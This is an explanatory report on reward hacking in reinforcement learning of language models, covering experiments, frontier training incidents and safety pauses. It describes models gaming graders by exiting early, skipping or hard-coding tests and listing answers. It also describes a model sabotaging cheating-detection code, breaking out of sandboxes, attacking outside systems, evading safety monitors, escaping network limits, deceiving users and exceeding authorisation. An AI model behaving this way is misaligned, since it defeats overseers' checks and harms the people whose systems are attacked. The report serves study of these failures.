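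Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict eight training plans for a model with 4 billion. The predicted median onset was off by 11% on average. Real runs varied so much that the median onset in five runs of a plan differed by 24% from the median in five other runs of the same plan. One run without an exploit is therefore weak evidence that a training plan is safe.

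Deng and colleagues report that Jessica Li's *Systematic reward hacking and prime sprints* (Prime Intellect, 2026) found that an exploit's initial frequency gives some indication of when it will take over. In their own runs, initial frequency was not enough to predict onset. Some policies that cheated more often at the start took longer to reach onset than policies that rarely cheated. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' success in using exposure as a predictor, because they mainly ranked tricks that competed within the same run, while Deng and colleagues compared runs with different starting policies, problem orders and settings.

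Two common ways to scale up training made exploitation begin earlier. One was to generate more rollouts for each problem. An exploit with a 0.1% chance of appearing in any one rollout has a 1.6% chance of appearing in a group of 16 and a 6.2% chance in a group of 64. The other was to start with easy problems and move on to hard ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that this puts most of the hard problems late in the run, when the policy has already found an exploit and produces few correct answers to compete with it.

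The order of problems can also delay cheating. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orders that looked safer, then tested them in real runs. Cheating took over 97% later on average than with four ordinary orders, so the developer could train for almost twice as long before it did. Yet the share of problems the model solved honestly before that point improved by only 4.7% in relative terms. In this setting, most of the extra steps added very little ability, so a long delay in cheating does not imply a similarly large gain in what the model can do.

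The simulator needs real runs with the same loophole and a detector for the exploit, so it can help predict when an exploit will appear only if the developer has already found it but not fixed it.

### What the policy learns before it cheats

Training can prepare a policy to cheat long before cheating becomes common. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on competitive programming problems. The training tests were incomplete and had three loopholes, one of which accepted an object coded to compare as equal to anything. A complete set of tests, not used in training, measured the true reward.

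The pass rate on the training tests climbed to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the training tests and almost none of the complete ones. Such programs did not make up a quarter of the rollouts until about step 164. That was some 60 steps after the peak, so a developer who waited for obvious hacks would have stopped the run too late. During those steps, the model produced more programs that passed the training tests but only some of the complete ones.

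Beigi and colleagues also showed each saved version of the model a fixed set of programs. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. Two judges scored the answers. The model began to do noticeably better at recognising correct programs around step 27, at predicting the grader's decision around step 47, and at explaining exploits around step 103.

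A combined measure of these skills predicted sustained hacking about 40 steps in advance. It was most useful when a run still showed little hacking. Among saved versions that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high scores were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

At least in this setting, the model also came to cheat knowingly. At step 40, when it considered programs that cheated, its reasoning presented 82% of them as correct solutions. By step 200 that had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the reasoning acknowledged that the program was wrong.

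Beigi and colleagues tested whether a better grader could reverse the hacking. They took the model at step 180, when it was hacking 40% of the time, and continued training it with the complete tests. Within 20 steps, hacking fell to 6% and the share of programs that passed both sets of tests recovered towards 49%. The model hadn't lost its ability to program, which is encouraging for developers who want to repair a run.

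But the model still knew how to cheat. After 80 steps of good grading, it did almost as well as before on the questions about exploits. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A developer who repairs one environment may therefore have much less time to catch the next flaw. Restoring a copy saved just before cheating became common may not help enough either, since that copy may already have learned most of what it needs to cheat.

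### A failure to produce hacking

Not every flawed environment leads to cheating. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a test set of about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier. The exploits ranged from adding a particular comment to changing the inputs from which the verifier calculated the expected outputs. EleutherAI put hints in the prompts so that a model could in principle work out each flaw.

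The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts. The models learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one published run, the gap between the scores from the flawed verifiers and those from a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of that gap came from programs that didn't cheat but had bugs the weak tests missed.

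EleutherAI trained several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5%. Qwen could find new kinds of exploit when asked, but training didn't give it a general tendency to look for them.

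Yet Qwen 3 models learned to cheat quickly in the SimHack experiments. The most likely explanation is that those runs had a single exploit that worked on every problem, so each success made the next one more likely. In EleutherAI's collection of 26 exploits, each exploit receives only a small part of the training, and what the policy learns about one may not help with another. A large developer's training mix is similar in that it has many environments with many different flaws. Cheating could therefore stay confined to a few environments for a long time, unless the model learns a habit that works in all of them.

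### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Exploits can also be much harder to notice than replacing a test. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the difference. A correct rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier checked only whether the answer assigned the right direction to each train, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

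The researchers tested for such lists by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the names change, but a list of the old names fails.

They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, an open model whose developer publishes its training method. The runs differed only in whether the reward came from the ordinary check or the stricter check with new names. Under the ordinary check, the training reward and the stricter measure rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept climbing while the stricter measure levelled off, and after 500 steps the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. Under the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

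Only the verifier differed, so this is good evidence that the flaw caused the exploit. A developer who stopped at step 200 would have missed it. The levelling-off also resembles the plateau that planted errors produced in arithmetic. However, the gap shows how misleading the training reward had become, not how much ability the model lost.

Helff and colleagues tested finished models and found no shortcuts in those they believed had not trained with verifiable rewards. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 took four shortcuts and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took 368. GPT-5 mini took none at its lowest reasoning effort and more than 80 at its highest. Models took most of their shortcuts on harder tasks, consistent with the results from maths and programming. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained these models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

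A comparison between two open models comes closer to isolating training length. Olmo 3 32B took no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13. Olmo 3.1 also solved fewer of the 250 easiest tasks, 81% compared with 99%, but only two of its shortcuts were on those tasks, so they explain very little of the drop. The 13 cases show that an exploit had appeared, but they are far too few to show that it had stopped the model from improving.

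### Does longer training teach a model to serve the grader?

A learned exploit works only where the same flaw exists, but a model that learns to work out what its grader rewards can look for flaws anywhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

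Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They took versions saved at different points in one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents saying that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies were given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

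| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version responded much more strongly to the grader's supposed preferences. In 14 coding tests, later versions also followed the grader's supposed style preferences more closely, on average, when these conflicted with those of users or developers. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that didn't involve a grader, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

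Learning to exploit rewards may strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested GPT-OSS 120B before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests, and the average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

None of this measures capability. When the grader is accurate, a reward-seeking model does the task as well as any other, so reward-seeking needn't slow training. It becomes a problem when the grader has flaws, because the model is more likely to look for them. It can also make a capable model too untrustworthy to release.

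The trend comes from one run of one model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in its starting model, tasks and training, any of which could explain the different result.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Evolutionary biology has an equation for how traits spread, the Price equation, which researchers have begun to apply to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, a trait becomes more common if the individuals that have it do better than average. For a policy, the individuals are rollouts, and the pressure on a trait is the average over the group of

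advantage × (1 if the rollout has the trait, 0 if not)

Honest successes and exploits can both reinforce the same general habit. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, one correct program and two hard-coded ones each had an advantage of +1.29. The pressure towards correct programs was 1.29/8, or 0.16, and the pressure towards hard-coding was twice that. If the model had begun all three by working out what the tests check, and had not done so in any of the failures, the pressure towards that habit would have been 0.48, the sum of the two.

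*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features inside a model during 20 steps of training on school maths problems. The equation accurately accounted for how the features changed. The reward depended only on correct answers, but training also selected features that tended to accompany correct answers.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

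Suppose a developer has compute for a million rollouts and divides them equally among ten environments. An exploit that works in only one environment and appears in 1 in 10,000 rollouts there would turn up about 10 times. With 1,000 environments, it would have only about a 10% chance of turning up at all. An equally rare exploit that works in every environment would turn up about 100 times in both cases. Spreading the same number of rollouts over more environments therefore gives the model fewer chances to learn narrow exploits, but doesn't affect how often general ones appear.

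*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a mathematical toy model. In the model, reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is varied enough. The rarer it starts out, the more varied the training has to be.

The argument works only if what the model learns in one environment carries over to others. EleutherAI's results suggest that this depends on the model, since GPT-OSS carried its cheating over to new exploits and Qwen mostly didn't. Honest problem-solving is also a general strategy, so training on varied environments strengthens it too. Whether cheating or honest problem-solving gains more depends on how often each earns reward, which depends on how many graders have flaws. Developers can't easily avoid the risk by training on a narrower mix of tasks, because the model would then learn less that is useful elsewhere.

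## What frontier training runs have shown

A few companies carry out the largest training runs and publish little about them. To judge whether an exploit limited one of these runs, an outsider would need to know when the exploit appeared, how it affected the model's real ability, and whether more training still improved the model after developers fixed it. Developers sometimes describe the exploit and the fix, but they rarely publish the effect on ability, partly because measuring it properly would mean repeating an expensive run with a better grader.

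### Exploits that appeared during a run

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI in March 2025, was one of the first detailed accounts of reward exploits. It describes a reasoning model trained in coding environments that rewarded it for passing unit tests. The model found two exploits that worked on whole classes of tasks. One ended the program before the tests ran, with an exit code that the grader counted as success. The other raised an error that made the testing software skip the tests.

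At first, the model rarely ended the program early, and did so on tasks it could barely solve, if at all. Training reinforced this exploit until the model used it in almost every environment. Varying the tasks gave little protection because they all shared the same testing software. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of these exploits, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. OpenAI repaired the flaw.

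Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that wrote expected test values into a program it was supposed to speed up. Anthropic detected the model's tendency to cheat only late in training. Since then, it has built tools to monitor what models learn during reinforcement learning, first a handful of classifiers and later an automated review of every environment before and during a run.

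Those tools worked better in February 2026, during the reinforcement learning run for Claude Mythos Preview. The model began to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It had learned this in environments whose prompts did mention one. It also kept adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed the run.

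Three days would be 5% of a 60-day run or 10% of a 30-day one, so the direct loss of time was probably modest. The run also produced a strong model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see Mythos as a step up from the existing trend. The finished model also cheated less than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the safety report that Anthropic published with the model, gives cheating rates of 37.5% for the new model and 45% for Opus 4.6, or 20% and 37.5% when the prompt told the models not to cheat. These problems have no honest solution, so the rates are weak evidence of how often either model cheats on ordinary work.

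This is the clearest public case of a frontier developer catching an exploit, fixing its cause and continuing. It supports the view that developers can reduce the problem of exploits with effort. But it covers only the habits Anthropic noticed, and one of them, writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, was unusually easy to spot.

| Run | What went wrong | Published effect on ability | What the developer did |
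|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reasoning model, described in 2025 | The model ended programs early or skipped the tests | None | Repaired the flaw |
| DeepSeek-R1, training with a reward model | The reward model's score rose without real improvement | Results on Codeforces problems got worse | Limited preference rewards to the last 400 steps |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The model developed a tendency to cheat | None | Detected it late and built better monitoring |
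| Claude Mythos Preview | The model wrote to an imaginary reviewer and piled on disclaimers | None | Went back three days, changed the environments and resumed |

Only DeepSeek published a measure of ability that fell as the reward rose, and it used a neural reward model as the grader. The public record doesn't show whether the exploits in OpenAI's and Anthropic's runs wasted a little compute or would have stopped progress if nobody had intervened.

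### Training on flawed environments on purpose

To study how learning exploits affects a model, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a pretrained model about ways to game its rewards, then trained it on real coding tasks, as The Decoder describes. One of these ways was to end a program early with a successful exit code, the same trick that had spread through OpenAI's run. Once the model learned to cheat, it also scored worse on tests of broader misbehaviour. In one of those tests, it tried about 12% of the time to sabotage code that would have helped researchers detect cheating. The experiment was published in November 2025.

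Because the hints made sure that the model found the exploits, the experiment can't show how often a model would find them by itself. In August 2026, Anthropic described a run closer to ordinary training, in which a model in the same class as its large Opus models was trained on 80 of the company's own reinforcement learning environments. Each environment had either been hacked during at least one real training run or turned out to be hackable when staff reviewed it.

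After training, the model pursued high scores strongly and would do harm to complete a task. Anthropic tested it in simulations where another language model made up the result of every action. It broke out of its simulated sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked simulated company systems. It also gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

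Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models. None of them misbehaved as much as the model with the extra training, which is good evidence that the training caused the change. A model trained on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would be an even closer comparison, since any extra reinforcement learning might make a model more persistent.

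The experiment also used only vulnerable environments, whereas Anthropic flagged just over 10% of its production mix in April 2026, and some of those environments were broken rather than exploitable. The result shows how exploits can affect a model's behaviour when they dominate its training. It is little evidence about capability, because the tests measured what the model was willing to do, not how well it could program.

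During tests in 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Anthropic hypothesised that its failure to remove every flawed environment had contributed to its incidents.

Anthropic's later investigation only partly supported that hypothesis. The company looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it had reached the real internet. Investigators found biased reasoning in training rollouts, but it did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. They found no single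 root cause.

Adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In a recreation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. So more reinforcement learning can reduce misbehaviour as well as cause it, depending on what the environments reward. But Anthropic warns that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

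### Ability kept rising

If exploits had already limited reinforcement learning to small gains, models that started from similar pretraining should have stopped improving. The best public evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote it in response to an OpenAI proposal that developers pace their work by agreeing on limits to pretraining loss.

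Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A lower loss means better predictions. Since later training doesn't affect this number, two models with the same loss but different abilities must owe the difference to something that happened afterwards. Kaplan compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports these figures:

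| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of the others but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o and 12 below o3. Claude models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The losses of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost identical, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

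Reinforcement learning probably explains much of these gains, but the figures don't isolate its effect. OpenAI's o1 and o3 also produce much longer reasoning before they answer, and Ord attributes a large part of reinforcement learning's benefit to this. Developers may also have changed other parts of later training.

Some of the models that gained the most also had documented trouble with graders. Anthropic caught Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating late, yet the model improved on its predecessor by 7 points, more than twice the previous improvement. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 increasingly followed what it took to be its grader's preferences as training went on. OpenAI notes that several frontier models reason explicitly during training about what a grader will reward, even without being prompted. Exploits and grader-seeking therefore didn't prevent large improvements in these models.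 Their scores can't show whether the same compute would have produced much larger improvements with better graders.

Wider trends also point to continued progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over a two-year period as over the previous two years. It notes that the speed-up roughly coincided with developers' growing focus on reinforcement learning.

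The timing of the acceleration is approximate. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024 on its index, several months before OpenAI released the first version of o1. On another measure, the length of tasks models can complete, the acceleration came in October 2024.

Progress may have sped up again since then. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent months examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

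The acceleration METR measured is some evidence against the view that flawed graders had already nearly stopped progress. But METR measured the pace of the whole company, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems that help with research. If researchers find improvements twice as fast, overall progress can accelerate even if each training run still reaches its limit as early as before. An outsider would need the training curves to tell whether this is happening.

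The details of frontier training runs remain private. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz says the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

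### Less compute than outsiders assumed

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that most of the recent growth in capability came from algorithmic progress. McCandlish made the same points in a statement reported by IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders had generally overestimated the training compute.

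The 100,000 GPU-hour run by Khatri and colleagues used roughly 1.4 × 10²³ operations, assuming each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would have used about 700 times as much, counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't say how it divides compute between the two stages, so its reinforcement learning may have used much less than 700 times the compute of the largest published experiment.

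Kaplan's statement is consistent with graders limiting progress. If better methods matter more than bigger runs, a developer who reaches a ceiling should change the method. That change may have nothing to do with the grader, as when Khatri and colleagues fixed the arithmetic in the final layer. But "algorithmic progress" usually means any improvement that gets more ability out of the same compute, and a grader that rejects exploits can do that. Suppose a developer halves the share of reinforced rollouts that are exploits, and the model then reaches the same score in fewer steps. On a chart of ability against compute, this would look the same as a better learning algorithm.

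The statement is therefore consistent with all three views of what limits reinforcement learning. To distinguish between them, Anthropic would have to measure how much of its gains came from better graders, more varied tasks, more stable training and better pretraining. It would also have to compare each of these gains with the gain from extra compute under the old method.

### Benchmarks can be fooled too

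Most evidence of continued progress comes from benchmarks, which models can exploit as they can exploit graders in training. NIST discusses cheating on evaluations alongside reward hacking in training because in both cases a model can find a loophole in the task. Coding benchmarks built from public software are especially vulnerable, because the model may have seen the published fix during pretraining, or an agent with internet access may look it up during the test.

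A benchmark can overstate two models' scores without overstating the relative improvement between them. Suppose a model passes 60% of a benchmark and its successor passes 75%. If 10% of each model's passes came from looking up the answer, the corrected scores are 54% and 67.5%, and the successor is still 25% better. But if the share of looked-up answers rose from 10% to 28%, both corrected scores are 54% and the successor is no better. An evaluator who wants to know whether training helped therefore has to block the shortcut for both models, because a lower score for the newer model alone shows only that its original score was too high.

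Testing on new tasks is another safeguard. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers, so it built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On this set, GPT-6 Astra still succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

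Each of the 20 tasks is worth 5 percentage points, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain. New tasks protect against answers memorised in training, but not against an agent that finds a published fix while it works. The most convincing evidence of real skill came from two attacks that used previously unknown flaws, because the model couldn't have copied them from a published solution.

### Have fields with better graders advanced faster?

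If a lack of robust graders is the main limit, progress should be fastest where cheating is hardest. Cheating is hardest in formal mathematics, where a program called a proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A policy therefore earns nothing for a confident tone or a plausible but wrong step. The main remaining weakness is that someone may translate a problem into formal language incorrectly, which can let a policy earn full reward by proving something easier.

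Early progress roughly followed this pattern. In 2025 Sholto Douglas, who worked on scaling reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* that reinforcement learning could now produce expert performance with the right feedback. He thought this had been conclusively shown only in maths and competitive programming, where a program can check the answers. Models had not yet reached that level on long agentic tasks, he said, but he expected much better evidence from software engineering by the end of the year. DeepSeek similarly made large gains in maths but had no reliable way to scale up reinforcement learning for writing.

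How easily a task can be repeated may have mattered more than how accurately it can be graded. The tests used in software repair are much easier to fool than a maths answer key, yet Cursor kept scaling up reinforcement learning for coding. Online shopping tasks are easy to check, but models learned to use websites much more slowly than they learned to code. Patel attributed this to the difficulty of repeating such tasks.

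Maths and coding have other advantages. The internet has a lot of text about both, so models start with useful strategies. Maths attempts are cheaper to run because they need no simulated website or office. Developers spend more on coding because they can sell it and it speeds up their own research. Good graders also make progress easier to measure, so a model might improve just as much at writing without anyone being able to show it as clearly.

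Security testing shows another problem with comparing fields by the quality of their graders. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to obtain a secret piece of text from a target computer. Checking the text is easy and almost error-free, but a model passes whether it broke into the target as intended or stole the text from somewhere else. OpenAI tested for this after agents working on ExploitGym, another security evaluation, compromised an outside company's systems. It added tempting opportunities to the hardest tasks, so that models could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, pursued these opportunities in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

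A grader can judge the final answer perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour. If it checks only whether a password is correct, for example, it can't distinguish a stolen password from one obtained by the intended route. Proofs avoid this problem because a finished proof contains everything required to check it. A fair comparison between fields would have to count this kind of error. It would also require the reinforcement learning compute spent on each field, the grader's error rate late in training, and the gain from a given increase in compute. Developers don't routinely publish those figures.

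### When training stops for safety

Developers can also pause reinforcement learning while it is still improving a model. OpenAI stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the ExploitGym incident, in which its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer while it set stricter requirements for their environments, and restarted the main one on 28 August 2026. Anthropic paused its riskier environments for several weeks and built a classifier to stop models from trying to escape. It designed the version used in training so that the model wouldn't learn from it to evade the monitor. By the end of August Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some environments were still on hold until they had a manual review or a better classifier.

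OpenAI had to stop training again in September, after an internal research model that was supposed to have no internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI ended the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added more precautions.

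These pauses limited how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic could use at the time, because a model that can attack its surroundings needs a more secure place to train. None of the pauses suggests that more training had stopped making the models more capable.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced in late September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that, in tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond what the user had authorised without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

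Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that had otherwise become more useful. It was better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before the work is done. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope.

One possible cause is a grader that rewards finished tasks without checking whether the model had permission. Suppose the model finishes the job in five of eight rollouts by using a tool it wasn't authorised to use, and stops to ask in the other three. If nobody answers during training, those three never finish and score 0. GRPO then gives each of the five finished rollouts an advantage of about +0.77 and each of the other three about −1.29. The model would learn to be more persistent and not to ask, and OpenAI saw both behaviours in GPT-6.1 Astra.

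But OpenAI has not said this happened. When it shelved the model, it said it still had to investigate what caused the regression. Changes to pretraining, weaker safety training or a deliberate attempt to reduce laziness could have produced the same behaviour without any exploit. The September incident doesn't help explain the regression, because OpenAI says it involved a different model.

More capable models do not always behave worse. IT之家 reports figures from Kaplan showing that Anthropic's automated misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for the larger Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). He cautions that models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI credited part of GPT-6 Astra's good behaviour to more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning. But Mint reports that the UK's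 AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's own simulations. A model could pass its developer's tests but fail someone else's, so the amount of training compatible with a safe release depends partly on who does the testing.

OpenAI overcame at least some of these problems within a few months. The later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's public tests, although those tests don't cover every way GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. OpenAI had also planned to keep refining GPT-6.1 Astra's underlying model, so shelving the release did not necessarily waste the compute that went into it.
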